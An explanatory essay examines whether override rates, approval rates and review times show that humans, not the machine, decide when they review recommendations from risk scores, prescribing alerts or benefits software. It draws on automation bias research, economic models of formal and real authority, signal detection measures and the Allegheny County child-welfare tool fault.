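# Override rates, approval rates and review times as evidence of whether humans still decide

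## What overrides, approvals and review times record

Many organisations let a computer system propose a decision and require a person to approve it. Courts do this with risk scores, such as statistical estimates of the chance that a defendant will be arrested again. Hospitals do it with software that checks prescriptions, insurers with claims, and armies with lists of possible targets. Laws and internal policies usually call this human oversight. Records of the approvals show how often people override the system's proposal, how often they accept it, and how long they take. Defenders and critics of these systems both cite such figures as evidence about who makes the decision.

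In an imaginary benefits office, a system recommends refusing a claim because the claimant's declared income differs from the tax records. A clerk opens the claim at 10:14:05 and sees the recommendation, a one-line explanation and two buttons. At 10:14:50 she presses "accept". The refusal goes out under her name, and a log stores the case number, the recommendation, her choice and both times.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, divide what an overseer should do in those 45 seconds into four steps. She monitors the output, assesses the risk that something is wrong with it, decides whether to act, and intervenes if necessary. The log records her decision and any intervention, but it doesn't show whether she monitored the output or assessed the risk, because those steps happen in her head.

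Oversight is *nominal* when the rules require a person to approve or review, whether or not the review could change anything. It is *effective* when the review changes outcomes that should change, above all when the machine is wrong. Gaube and colleagues judge effectiveness by whether harms become less likely and less severe. The European Union's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025), a briefing on how such oversight fails, contrasts effective oversight with a procedural formality (European data-protection guidance uses the phrase "token gesture").

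A signature cannot separate the two. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that a reviewer is effective only if she has causal power over the result, enough knowledge to recognise a risk and what would avert it, control over her own conduct, and intentions that fit the role. A job so dull that any normal person's mind would wander does not meet the third condition. They also describe "pseudo-options", which only seem to let a person influence the system, such as a broken stop button or a workplace where nobody acts on what the reviewer does. The clerk's signature would look the same if her supervisor reversed every objection, if she could not open the tax record, if she had a daily quota, or if she just trusted the software. It would also look the same if she had gone through the tax record line by line and found that the recommendation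 was right.

Simple trust is the hardest of these to detect because the log records the clerk's answer but not her reasons. *Deference* means accepting a recommendation because the machine made it, rather than reaching the same answer independently. The European Union's briefing treats a decision reached mainly through deference as equivalent to an automated one, even though a person entered it. The briefing cites an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that estimates the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. That rate is consistent with rubber-stamping, but it is also roughly what one would expect from careful officers using a system that is right 95% of the time.

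For tasks that are not urgent, the briefing suggests asking operators for their own decision before they see the system's. Logging that first decision alongside the final one would at least show how often operators change their answer after seeing the recommendation.

### How the measures work

The *override rate* is the share of machine recommendations or warnings after which the person does something else. The *approval rate* is the share of machine proposals that the person accepts. The two add up to 100% only when accepting and refusing are the only choices. If clerks can also amend a payment or pass the claim to a colleague, an office might have 90% acceptances, 4% refusals and 6% amendments or referrals, which one analyst might count as overrides and another might not.

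The denominator of an override rate is harder to choose than the numerator. Suppose an office handles 1,000 claims in a month. The system makes recommendations on 800 of them, 700 to pay and 100 to refuse, and clerks decide the other 200 unaided. Clerks override 30 recommendations, refusing 10 claims that the system recommended paying and paying 20 that it recommended refusing.

| Denominator | Overrides counted | Override rate |
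|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 claims | 30 | 3% |
| The 800 claims with a recommendation | 30 | 3.75% |
| The 100 recommendations to refuse | 20 | 20% |

A manager can cite 20% as evidence that the clerks think for themselves, while a critic can cite 3% as evidence that they don't, and both figures are calculated correctly. Only the bottom row is relevant to the narrower question of whether clerks protect claimants from wrongful refusals, because a recommendation to pay does not threaten the claimant.

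None of these rates depends on whether the overrides were correct. Suppose an audit later finds that 50 of the 800 recommendations were wrong. A *corrective override* is an override in one of those 50 cases. If all 30 overrides were corrective, the clerks caught 60% of the machine's errors. If none were, they caught no errors and overrode 30 correct recommendations. The override rate is 3.75% either way. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns against treating a high correction rate as good oversight, and asks auditors to read individual cases as well as the numbers. That takes far more work than querying a log, because somebody has to establish what the right answer was.

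An override rate also depends on what counts as one recommendation. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, studied 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York and computed acceptance per alert fired. For a typical clinician, between a quarter and a third of the alerts were repeats for the same patient within the same year. Suppose a doctor gets ten distinct warnings, heeds two and dismisses eight, and each of the eight comes back twice and he dismisses it each time. The same judgments give an override rate of 80% per warning and 92% (24 out of 26) per alert fired.

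The numerator also depends on how acceptance is defined. In that study, a reminder counted as accepted if the clinician clicked "accept" or opened the set of orders that the reminder highlighted. A doctor who read the reminder and then ordered the vaccine another way would presumably count as having ignored it.

*Review time* is the interval between opening a case for review and entering the decision. The median is usually a safer summary than the mean, because a case left open over lunch can badly distort the mean. Without timestamps, dividing the total time available by the number of cases gives the average time available for each. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave workshop participants 20 minutes to check the marks that an AI system had assigned to 82 test answers. That is about 15 seconds per answer, a little less than the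 20 seconds officers reportedly spent on some AI-generated military targets. Many participants tried to check every answer anyway, and found this ineffective and frustrating.

Whether 15 seconds is too short depends on the task. The European Union's briefing compares confirming that a photograph shows a person driving with judging whether it shows a traffic offence, which may take much longer. A very short review time can rule out a full reading, since nobody reads a forty-page file in 15 seconds, but a long one rules out much less. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* discusses an effect that researchers call "looking-but-not-seeing", in which participants opened enough information to show that the automated advice was wrong, and so would look diligent in a log, but followed the advice anyway.

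### Who moves first

The word "override" covers two very different acts. A judge who receives a system's recommendation to detain a defendant overrides it by releasing him. When a doctor overrides a warning about a drug interaction, the doctor's decision comes before the system's response. He has already written the prescription when the warning appears, and he overrides it by leaving the prescription unchanged.

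The judge overrides the machine by replacing its answer with her own, while the doctor overrides a warning by leaving his own answer in place. A doctor who never reads the warnings will have an override rate close to 100%, and anyone who interpreted that rate as they would the judge's would think him exceptionally independent. His overrides show that his first decision stood, but they are no evidence that he reconsidered it.

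The outcome when the person does nothing matters just as much. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) distinguishes a human who is a necessary link in each decision from one who can step into a process that otherwise runs without her. Suppose the clerk in the benefits office is ill for a week. If every refusal has to wait for her, a backlog builds up and the approval rate does not change. If refusals go out automatically after two days unless she objects, the office records a week of 100% approval, and an analyst who has only the percentage cannot tell that she was absent. The automatic arrangement is not worse in every case. The paper allows that someone who is really able to monitor and step in may oversee better than someone who signs each item as a formality.

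### Habits that move the numbers

Psychologists and medical researchers have described several habits that push these rates up or down for reasons unconnected with the merits of the case.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow automated advice, or overlook what it misses, despite contrary information. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the idea comes from research on human factors in aviation. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring tools, quotes the standard definition from Mosier and colleagues, in which people use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The definition includes omission errors, in which people fail to notice a problem because the system did not flag it, and commission errors, in which they follow a wrong instruction.

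In *Automation*, an early report for NASA, Skitka gave 80 undergraduates a simulated flying task with 100 events that required a response. Half of them had a monitoring aid that announced events and told them what to do. The aid failed to announce six events and gave wrong directions on six others. Participants knew that it was fallible and that their gauges were always accurate. Those with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while those without it missed 0.18 of the same six. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directions, but they gave more correct responses overall, 88.67 against 83.68. Relying on the aid was therefore a reasonable policy, but it failed in the cases where a human check was most needed.

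In this design, perfect checking and no checking would produce approval rates only about six percentage points apart. The aid gave 94 directions, of which 88 were right. A participant who followed only the right ones would have an approval rate of just under 94%, while one who followed every direction would have a rate of 100%. Neither figure includes the six events that the aid never announced, because there was no recommendation to approve or override. The gap is even smaller with more accurate systems, and *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* adds that highly accurate automation is known to increase automation bias.

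People can also rely too little on algorithms. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) used that term for a reluctance to use statistical forecasts even when they are more accurate than human ones. In their main design, participants forecast how well business students had done, then chose whether a person's forecasts or a statistical model's would determine their bonus. Those who had watched the model perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the human. Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person after the same mistake. Participants were choosing forecasts for a whole series of cases, which is quite different from reviewing cases one at a time. Still, if reviewers react the same way, an office's override rate could jump after one embarrassing error without any gain in accuracy.

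*Alert fatigue* means dismissing warnings by habit after seeing many irrelevant ones. The concept is used mainly in medicine, where earlier research found that clinicians override between 49% and 96% of alerts. Ancker and colleagues complained that researchers had never defined it well. They distinguished cognitive overload, in which clinicians receive too much uninformative material to pick out what matters, from desensitisation, in which clinicians respond less and less to an alert as they get used to it. The data partly supported overload. The likelihood of acceptance was 30% lower with each additional reminder per visit, but the number of patients made no difference. Desensitisation would make clinicians respond less to newly introduced reminders over time, and the data showed no such decline. Timing can also matter. Hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its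 Contributing Factors in Hospitals* described quickly dismissing alerts that appeared as soon as they opened a patient's chart to do something else.

Saying that the clerk decided the claim at 10:14 implies that she would have stopped the refusal if the tax record had turned out to be wrong, and that the claimant would then have received the money. Neither event occurred, and the log contains only events that did. The question is when records of overrides, approvals and review times justify concluding that the person, not the system, decided.

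## Four views of what a high approval rate shows

Suppose the clerk in the benefits office approves 99% of the software's proposals over a year, spending about 45 seconds on each case. People can accept both figures and still disagree about who decides the claims. Some would say the software does, because the clerk is only a rubber stamp. Others would call this delegation and say she stays in charge because she can refuse. On an error-tracking view, the 99% means little until somebody checks whether the software was wrong in the 1% she did not approve. On what might be called the upstream view, the clerk is the wrong person to watch, because her managers chose the software, its thresholds and her quota.

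### The rubber-stamp view

On this view, considering a case means reading and weighing the file, which takes time, and anyone who does this honestly for hundreds of files will refuse some of the proposals. If the log shows hardly any time spent and hardly any refusals, then the clerk did not consider the cases. The software decided whether to pay or refuse, and she contributed nothing to the decision.

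In *Liable, but Not in Control*, Wagner (2019) uses "quasi-automation" to describe an otherwise completely automated system that includes people as a basic rubber stamp. He examines self-driving cars, border searches based on passenger records, and content moderation on social media. European regulators take a similar view, in a passage that appears in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, a note from Spain's data-protection authority (AEPD). They still count decisions as solely automated if someone routinely applies automatically generated profiles "without any actual influence on the result". Laziness need not be the cause, since Verfassungsblog (2025), a legal commentary site, describes overseers who are unable, or perhaps unwilling, to evaluate a system critically, particularly a complex or highly specialised one.

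How much a run of approvals proves depends on how often the software is wrong. Suppose it is wrong in 5% of cases, and that a careful clerk would catch four-fifths of its errors and never refuse a correct recommendation. She would refuse 4% of the time, so her chance of approving 200 cases in a row would be 0.96^200, or about 0.03%. If a real clerk did approve all 200, it is very hard to believe that she was checking them. But if the software is wrong in only 0.5% of cases, the same careful clerk has about a 45% chance of approving all 200, so doing so is almost no evidence against her. The rubber-stamp view is therefore strongest when the system is known to make mistakes and the approvals run into the hundreds.

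In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) used the worry about rubber stamps to argue against such policies. Of the 41 policy documents he collected from around the world, 20 restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, 14 stress human discretion, and 7 ask for "meaningful" human input without giving a standard for judging it. These policies treat algorithms as acceptable in government if a person keeps some control over the final decision.

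Green argues first that people mostly cannot do what the condition requires. In the research he reviews, they defer to automated advice, judge its accuracy badly, and tend to override it in ways that make decisions worse. Explanations of the algorithm's output can even increase trust in wrong recommendations. The condition therefore gives little protection. He argues second that it still reassures politicians and the public, and gives agencies and vendors an operator to blame when something goes wrong. He concludes that oversight rules legitimise flawed algorithms without making them safer.

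Green accepts that a process in which people rarely override the algorithm is almost solely automated, but he denies that more overrides would fix it. He argues that if an agency would not trust an algorithm without a significant number of overrides, it should improve the algorithm or stop using it. This is harsher than the usual complaint about rubber stamps, which clerks could answer by overriding the algorithm more often.

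The evidence on people's overrides is mixed, however. Green himself cites an evaluation of a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which found that staff overrode many of the tool's errors. He also expects better training and design to help somewhat, though he says how much is an open empirical question. His case against human oversight would be weaker in any setting where reviewers reliably caught errors.

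### The delegation view

The agencies and vendors that Green criticises say that people in the clerk's position are free to reject a tool's advice. The department that runs the Allegheny tool stresses that its supervisors have "full discretion" over screening decisions. Arnold Ventures, which developed a risk assessment for defendants awaiting trial, emphasises that judges need not follow it.

The reasoning behind such statements is reasonable. If advice is good, people who use it well will usually agree with it, and a person who could have refused it but chose not to has exercised her authority. A sound arrangement would therefore produce a high approval rate, and a low rate would be a reason to replace either the software or the clerk.

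Economists modelled this precisely long before anyone applied it to AI. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) defines *formal authority* as the right to decide and *real authority* as effective control over decisions. In its model, a superior holds formal authority, and a subordinate looks for projects and proposes one. There are at least three possible projects, which all look alike until someone investigates. For each party, at least one project is bad enough that choosing blindly is worse than doing nothing.

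Both then investigate. The superior has probability *E* of learning what every project is worth, and otherwise learns nothing. The same is true of the subordinate, with probability *e*. Trying harder raises these probabilities, but both dislike the effort. If the subordinate has learned something, he proposes the project he likes best, which may not be the one the superior would have preferred.

What the superior does next depends on what she knows. If her own investigation succeeded, she picks her favourite project, whatever the subordinate proposed. If it failed, she has three options. Picking a project blindly has a negative expected value, and doing nothing is worth zero. Approving the proposal is worth *αB* on average, where *B* is the value to her of her favourite project and *α*, a number above zero and at most one, measures how closely the subordinate's interests match hers. Since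 *αB* is positive, she approves. Her expected payoff is

*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB* − *g*(*E*)

where *g*(*E*) is the cost of her investigation. The first term covers the cases she decides from her own knowledge, and the second covers the cases in which she approves a proposal that she cannot assess for herself. Aghion and Tirole use the word "rubber-stamps" for the second group, without any reproach. The payoff is highest when the benefit of investigating a little more equals its cost:

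(1 − *eα*)*B* = *g*′(*E*)

The left side shrinks as *e* and *α* grow, so the superior gains less from looking when the subordinate is better informed and better aligned.

In this example, the clerk is the superior and the software is the subordinate. The software always has a proposal (*e* = 1), and a correct decision is worth 100 to the clerk. The proposal is the decision she would want in 90% of cases and is worth nothing to her in the rest. Investigating takes 50*E*² off her payoff, so the best *E* is 0.1. She finds the correct decision herself in one case in ten and approves the other nine on trust, for an average payoff of 90.5. Approving everything unread would give her 90, and investigating everything would give her only 50, because the time spent would outweigh the gains. She disagrees with the proposal in one in ten of the cases she investigates, so she refuses 1% of all proposals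 and approves 99%.

This clerk is not negligent, but in 90% of cases she approves what the software proposed, and she would have approved its second choice just as readily. Aghion and Tirole assign real authority in those cases to the subordinate, which here is the software. Their model therefore supports the claim that frequent approval can be sensible, but weakens the claim that whoever can refuse decides.

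It also depends entirely on *α*, which the model takes as given. An actual clerk can only learn whether to trust the software from the cases she investigates. If the software got worse and matched her judgement only half the time, a clerk who still investigated one case in ten would see her refusals rise from 1% to 5%. A clerk who had stopped investigating would still approve 100% of cases and would have no evidence from her own work that the software had got worse.

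In the original model, the superior also has a reason to hold back, because a human subordinate who expects to lose the decision puts in less effort. Software does not react this way, but the clerk might. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts the model so that a person and an AI both look for the best option on an employer's behalf. Even when the person holds the right to decide, she puts in less effort as the AI improves, because she can fall back on its suggestion.

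With one of the simple cost functions they use, her effort is 1 − *βE*, where *E* is now the chance that the AI finds an answer and *β* is how well its answer suits her. If *β* is 0.8 and *E* rises from 0.5 to 0.9, her effort falls from 0.6 to 0.28, and the share of cases in which she accepts the AI's suggestion rises from 20% to about 65%, although her formal authority has not changed. Athey and colleagues also show that an employer may sometimes do better with an "antagonistic" AI, biased against the worker's interests, because she will then work harder to avoid its choices.

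Software can also gain real authority by selecting the options people see. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies the distinction between formal and real authority to systems that propose options and frame the trade-offs. It warns that managers who keep the final signature may still lose control. The clerk with two buttons can accept or refuse, but she may never see a third option, such as asking the claimant to explain the difference in income.

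### The error-tracking view

Someone who takes the error-tracking view would ask whether the clerk would have stopped a wrong recommendation, and whether the 1% she refused were the software's mistakes. Her 99% approval rate alone would neither impress nor alarm them. They reason that oversight exists to reduce the risk of harm, and that she reduces it only by intervening when harm is coming, so her refusals count in her favour only when the software is wrong.

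Sterz and colleagues supply the theory behind this. They ask what must be true of a reviewer for her to avert a risk reliably, and they arrive at four conditions. She needs *causal power* (power over the result), *epistemic access* (knowledge of the risk and its remedy), *self-control* and *fitting intentions*. An exhausted clerk may lack self-control, and one who cares only about clearing her queue lacks fitting intentions.

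They argue that the first three conditions are also what makes a person morally responsible for an outcome. They sum up the theory as "Effectiveness = Moral Responsibility + Fitting Intentions". Fitting intentions are needed because someone can be fully responsible and still do harm. Their example is a racist who oversees a university admissions system and deliberately overrides it whenever it ranks people of colour highly. He has power, knowledge and self-control, and his override rate might look like a sign of good oversight.

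*Don't blame me* (2026) gives some support to the link between effectiveness and responsibility. Participants in the experiment oversaw a system in a scenario that ended in a drone crash. Those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those with one, and saw a weaker causal connection between themselves and the crash. These self-reports don't measure what participants could have prevented, but they suggest that having a formal role without real options changes how overseers understand their part in the outcome.

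Several of the influences that Sterz and colleagues list would change an override rate without making anyone better at spotting errors. If the clerk has to file a report each time she departs from the recommendation, she may let a bad decision through because she doubts she could justify overriding it. If her job is badly designed, she may override outputs just to feel needed. A hiring manager whose goal is to invite the best candidates may be reluctant to correct an unfair ranking if she can do so only by inviting people who seem less suitable.

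None of the four conditions includes an override rate. They describe a capacity, which may leave no evidence. A clerk who meets all four will refuse nothing in a month when the software makes no mistakes, but she is still an effective overseer. To observe the capacity in use, someone has to examine cases where the software was wrong. That may be feasible for a benefit claim that can be checked against a tax record, but for a prison sentence there may be no agreed right answer, which makes it hard to tell whether overrides follow errors.

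The conditions can also be met to different degrees. Sterz and colleagues count a person as effective when she is effective enough for her context, but they don't specify how effective that is. A defender of the benefits office could accept the whole theory and choose a low threshold.

### The upstream view

Suppose the software recommends refusing a claim when the declared income and the tax record differ by more than £500, which produces 100 recommendations to refuse each month. A manager lowers the limit to £100, and the number rises to 300. The clerk approves 97% of the recommendations both before and after the change, so her refusals rise from 97 to 291 a month. The manager, if anyone, decided on the extra 194 refusals.

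The general argument from cases like this is that the people who choose a system's aim, its thresholds and the number of cases per reviewer settle most of the outcomes before any reviewer opens a file. Reviewers can change only the remaining outcomes, so their approval rate, whether high or low, reveals little about who is in control.

Green ends up close to this position. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a facial-recognition match that was clearly wrong, the police chief and the three companies behind the system blamed the investigators. Green replies that it was the chief and the vendors who decided to use the system, which by the chief's own account was wrong 96% of the time. He would replace human oversight with what he calls institutional oversight. An agency would have to justify in writing its decision to use an algorithm, with evidence that its proposed human review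 works, and could not start using the algorithm until the public had reviewed and approved that justification. The European Union's data-protection supervisor (EDPS, 2026) is less radical but also looks beyond the individual reviewer. In its checklist on human intervention, it says the effectiveness of oversight depends significantly on how an organisation designs and implements it.

Kevin Baum and Johann Laux provide the vocabulary for this view in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*. A person is *in the loop* if she is a necessary link in each decision, and *on the loop* if she can step into a process that otherwise runs without her. They compare the first role to a gate and the second to a switch. Older scales of automation did not mark this difference. On one influential scale, the computer at level 5 carries out its suggestion if a person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited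 time to veto before it goes ahead. The scale treats the move from level 5 to level 6 as one more step towards machine authority, but for Baum and Laux it gives the person a different kind of role.

A clerk whose signature is compulsory is a gate, however routine the signature is. Even if she approves everything unread, she is causally necessary for every refusal, since none goes out without her. In that sense the machine does not decide alone, which is awkward for the rubber-stamp view. But Baum and Laux do not count her as an overseer. They treat oversight as a switch's job, and their overseer must be prepared for the role and in a position to monitor the process consciously and to intervene when that would substantially reduce the risks. One person may be both gate and switch, but someone who has to keep the process moving is badly placed to stand back from it. Baum and Laux suggest giving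 a second, independent person the task of reviewing overall patterns.

A switch can also work at different times. The overseer may watch live and step in. She may review the logs each week and change how the system treats future cases. Or she may set limits in advance, which Baum and Laux call *anticipatory* involvement. Their example is a self-driving car's emergency brake, which acts too fast for any driver to correct, although the driver may be able to adjust how sensitive it is. A manager who sets the income limit in the benefits office, watches what happens and revises it is doing something similar, but her work would not appear in a log of approvals.

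The upstream view has a weakness that matters a good deal to claimants. The manager who chose the limit has never heard of the person whose claim it caught. She controls the policy, but it is a stretch to say that she decided the case. The taxonomy supports this distinction, because limits set in advance, like weekly reviews of the logs, act on the process and not on any single decision. If someone's circumstances are unusual in a way that the limit ignores, only the clerk could notice.

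### Where the views part

The sharpest disagreement is over whether a high approval rate shows deference. In the simple version of Aghion and Tirole's model, the superior refuses a share *E*(1 − *α*) of proposals, where *E* is the chance that she finds out for herself and 1 − *α* is the chance that she would then disagree. The clerk described earlier investigates one case in ten, disagrees in a tenth of those, and approves 99%. A colleague who investigates every case, with software that matches her judgement 99 times in 100, also approves 99%, but she decides all her cases while the clerk decides only a tenth of hers. Because the approval rate depends only on the product of *E* and 1 − *α*, someone who infers deference from a high rate is assuming that *E* is low, and someone who infers good advice is assuming that *α* is high.

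Holders of the rubber-stamp view disagree about whether frequent overrides show control. Green notes that several official guidance documents treat too much agreement as a sign of automation, which implies that people should disagree regularly. He rejects regular disagreement as a remedy, partly because judges in several American jurisdictions often override recommendations to release defendants, typically for the worse. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often superiors overrule subordinates as one measure of real authority, but warn that the count needs correcting for self-censorship, because a subordinate who expects a refusal does not make the proposal. A superior whose subordinates all do this may never have to overrule anyone. The same could happen with software if its developers kept retraining it on the clerk's past refusals, so that it rarely proposed anything she would refuse.

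The four views divide differently over short review times. On the rubber-stamp view, a review of a few seconds is close to proof that nobody considered the case. Aghion and Tirole would expect a perfectly rational superior to approve quickly whenever the matter is urgent, and to approve without checking when she trusts the subordinate enough. That explains her haste, but it also confirms that she is not in control. Sterz and colleagues count some very fast acts as real decisions, such as a worker hitting the stop button when she sees a factory robot about to injure someone. Unlike a clerk with a file to read, though, that worker can see everything she needs to see. Sterz and colleagues also caution that a few seconds may be too little time to understand a warning, and that a person may have no power over the outcome if the chance to override lasts only an instant. On the upstream view, a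 review time of 45 seconds per case is mainly evidence about whoever set the quota.

People may exercise control somewhere other than the approval step, for example when they configure the system. But somebody configured every system, so an organisation could always answer an embarrassing approval rate by pointing to the people who did. Baum and Laux rule this out by counting limits set in advance as corrective involvement, rather than just design, only if people can inspect how the system behaves in use and revise the limits accordingly. By that standard, the manager in the benefits office has some control over refusals if she can see the effect of the £100 limit and raise it again, but none if the vendor fixed the limit permanently before the office bought the software.

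## Whether reviewers object when the machine is wrong

An override rate mixes two things, how often a reviewer overrides the machine when it is wrong and how often she overrides it when it is right. Let *e* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *a* the probability that she overrides a wrong one, and *b* the probability that she overrides a right one. Then

override rate = *ea* + (1 − *e*)*b*

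A log of decisions gives the left side of this equation and none of the three quantities on the right, so very different offices can report the same figure. Take two benefits offices that both override 3% of recommendations. In the careful office, the software is wrong in 2% of cases and the clerks catch every error (*a* = 100%). They also override about 1% of the correct recommendations, out of excess caution. In the indifferent office, the software is wrong in 20% of cases and the clerks override 3% of everything, whether it is right or wrong. Per 1,000 recommendations, the results are:

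| | Careful office | Indifferent office |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 20 | 200 |
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 20 | 6 |
| Right recommendations overridden | 10 | 24 |
| Total overrides | 30 | 30 |
| Wrong recommendations approved | 0 | 194 |

A fifth of the indifferent office's 970 approvals are wrong. The share would be the same if nobody reviewed anything, so the clerks' reviews add work without protecting against the machine's errors.

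The override rate becomes more useful once an auditor knows *e*, even roughly. Each corrected error requires an override, so *a* can be no higher than the override rate divided by *e*. In the indifferent office that ceiling is 3/20, or 15%. An auditor who knew only the override rate and that the software was wrong a fifth of the time could conclude, without opening any overridden files, that most errors were getting through. But when the override rate is higher than the error rate, as in the careful office, the clerks might be catching all of the errors or none.

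### Separating skill from willingness

A simple improvement is to use *a* − *b*, which measures how much more likely a reviewer is to object when the machine is wrong than when it is right. The difference is 99 percentage points in the careful office and zero in the indifferent one.

Its weakness is that it also depends on how willing people are to object. If overriding means extra paperwork, for example, both *a* and *b* may fall, and the gap between them can shrink even though the clerk spots errors as well as before.

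Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study tasks such as spotting a faint blip on a radar screen, separates ability from willingness. It assumes that each case leaves the reviewer with some degree of suspicion. Her suspicion varies along a bell curve around one average for right recommendations, and along a bell curve of the same width around a higher average for wrong ones. She overrides whenever her suspicion passes a threshold. The measure *d*′ (pronounced "d-prime") is the distance between the two averages, counted in standard deviations:

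*d*′ = *z*(*a*) − *z*(*b*)

Here *z* converts a probability into a position on a standard bell curve, so *z*(50%) is 0, *z*(84%) is about 1 and *z*(16%) is about −1. Someone who cannot tell right recommendations from wrong ones has a *d*′ of zero wherever she sets her threshold for objecting. The table shows the results for one clerk with a *d*′ of 2 as she becomes more reluctant to object. The software she uses is wrong in 5% of cases.

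| Her threshold | *a* | *b* | *a* − *b* | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 84% | 16% | 68 points | 19% |
| Medium | 50% | 2% | 48 points | 5% |
| High | 16% | 0.1% | 16 points | 1% |

Her override rate falls from 19% to 1% while her skill stays the same. But a claimant would not find the constant *d*′ very comforting, because with the high threshold she lets 84% of the errors through. *d*′ measures whether she can tell that something is wrong, and *a* measures how much protection people get from her. (A perfect record makes *d*′ infinite, so analysts usually shade it down a little. Counting the careful office's 20 catches out of 20 as 19.5 gives a *d*′ of about 4.3.)

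To calculate any of these statistics, somebody has to know which recommendations were wrong, and few organisations do.

### A software fault in Allegheny County

Allegheny County, whose child-welfare tool Green discussed, learned this through an accident. Workers on the county's hotline take calls alleging abuse or neglect and decide whether to send each one for investigation. Since August 2016, a tool has shown them a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from administrative records. One model estimates the chance that the authorities will later place the child outside the home, and another estimates the chance of a further call about the child. The worker sees the highest score that either model gives to any child in the case. If the placement score is 18 or more, the screen also shows a "mandatory" flag, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to decline an investigation.

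*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reports that some live database queries returned zeros where the records contained real entries, so the tool displayed scores that differed from those its models would have produced with correct data. The researchers later recalculated the scores, so each call had a *shown* score, which the worker saw, and an *assessed* score, which she should have seen. If workers had simply followed the tool, they would have investigated calls with the same shown score at the same rate, whatever the assessed score was.

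Among calls with a shown score between 11 and 15, workers sent almost 60% for investigation when the score was too low, and around 30% otherwise. If an investigation counts as an objection to a middling score, *a* is about 60% and *b* about 30%, which gives a *d*′ of roughly 0.8. That is well below the *d*′ of the clerk in the table, but clearly above zero. The later stages of these cases also support the workers' choices. Of the calls in this range that were investigated, the county accepted more than half of the underestimated cases for services, compared with 15% of the others.

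Workers who never looked at the score would have produced a similar pattern, because they would have been responding to the families' real circumstances. De-Arteaga and colleagues therefore checked whether the tool had changed workers' decisions. Workers investigated 58% of the calls that would have qualified for the mandatory flag before the tool's launch, and 71% afterwards. So they were paying attention to the tool, at least for the riskiest families.

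Workers also overrode about a third of the flags, investigating only 66% of flagged calls, even though each override needed a supervisor's approval. When the flag was a mistake, they investigated 57%, an override rate of 43%. The overall override rate of 34% includes those mistaken flags, so the rate for correct flags can't be higher than 34%, and *a* − *b* is at least 9 points. That gap is smaller than the one for middling scores. Except in the top band, workers were also worse at noticing scores that were too high than scores that were too low.

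Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) studied the episode again in a longer paper with the same main title and a larger set of 23,626 referrals, 10,946 of them from after the launch. By their counts, the screen showed exactly the assessed score in only 22% of the later referrals, although many of the errors were small. Of the 2,849 referrals that should have had a mandatory flag, 1,958 had none.

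The longer paper also addresses a serious problem in the first analysis, which is that the fault did not affect cases at random. The researchers could predict the size of the error from other data about each case considerably better than chance. Families with underestimated scores may therefore have been at higher risk than other families with the same assessed score. If so, a higher rate of investigation would show that workers were not following the screen blindly, but it would not by itself show that their overrides were good.

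Fogliato and colleagues compared how often referrals were investigated and what happened after an investigation began, adjusting for the assessed score, the month, the worker and the type of allegation. Referrals with underestimated scores had about 1.7 times the odds of investigation that comparable, correctly scored referrals had. Once investigated, they had about 2.8 times the odds of ending in services for the family or a reopened case. Missing flags also did little harm, since workers investigated the highest-risk families at about the same rate with or without a flag.

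The result for mistaken flags is less reassuring, though it comes from only 41 referrals. Workers seemed to investigate the flagged families more often than similar families without a flag, and those investigations seemed to find less. Neither finding met the paper's strict threshold for statistical significance, but together they hint at automation bias.

This is consistent with the earlier finding that workers were more likely to override a flag when it was wrong, because the two papers make different comparisons. The 2020 paper compares mistaken flags with correct flags, while the 2022 paper compares families who had a mistaken flag with similar families who had none. A worker could override mistaken flags more often than correct ones and still investigate some families she would have left alone without a flag. A positive *a* − *b* is therefore compatible with some deference.

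Reviewers can also resist errors more easily in one direction than in the other. Fogliato and colleagues cite work by Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012) on Maryland judges, who sometimes received sentencing recommendations that other people had miscalculated. The judges became more lenient when the recommendation for a violent offence was too low by mistake, but tended to discount recommendations that were too high.

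In Allegheny, the workers' judgement also changed who got investigated, in a way that no override rate would show. If the tool alone had chosen the same total number of cases to investigate, it would have picked 66% of the referrals involving a Black child and 51% of the others. The workers, who could see the tool's scores, investigated 62% and 53%. The gap narrowed because they also weighed things the score left out, not because they followed the score more closely for one group than for the other.

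How far these findings apply to other systems depends on why the workers could correct the scores. They had heard the call, and they could open the records the software had misread, which still showed the family's real history. An error that comes from information nobody has would be much harder to catch. Many of the workers had also learned the job before the tool existed. Fogliato and colleagues wonder whether newer staff would do as well, and *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) gives some reason to doubt it. It studied screening at a child abuse hotline and found that less experienced workers followed the risk scores more closely than senior colleagues who had made such decisions before the tool arrived. Staff turnover in this field is high, so the workforce could get worse at catching errors even if the software and the rules stay the same.

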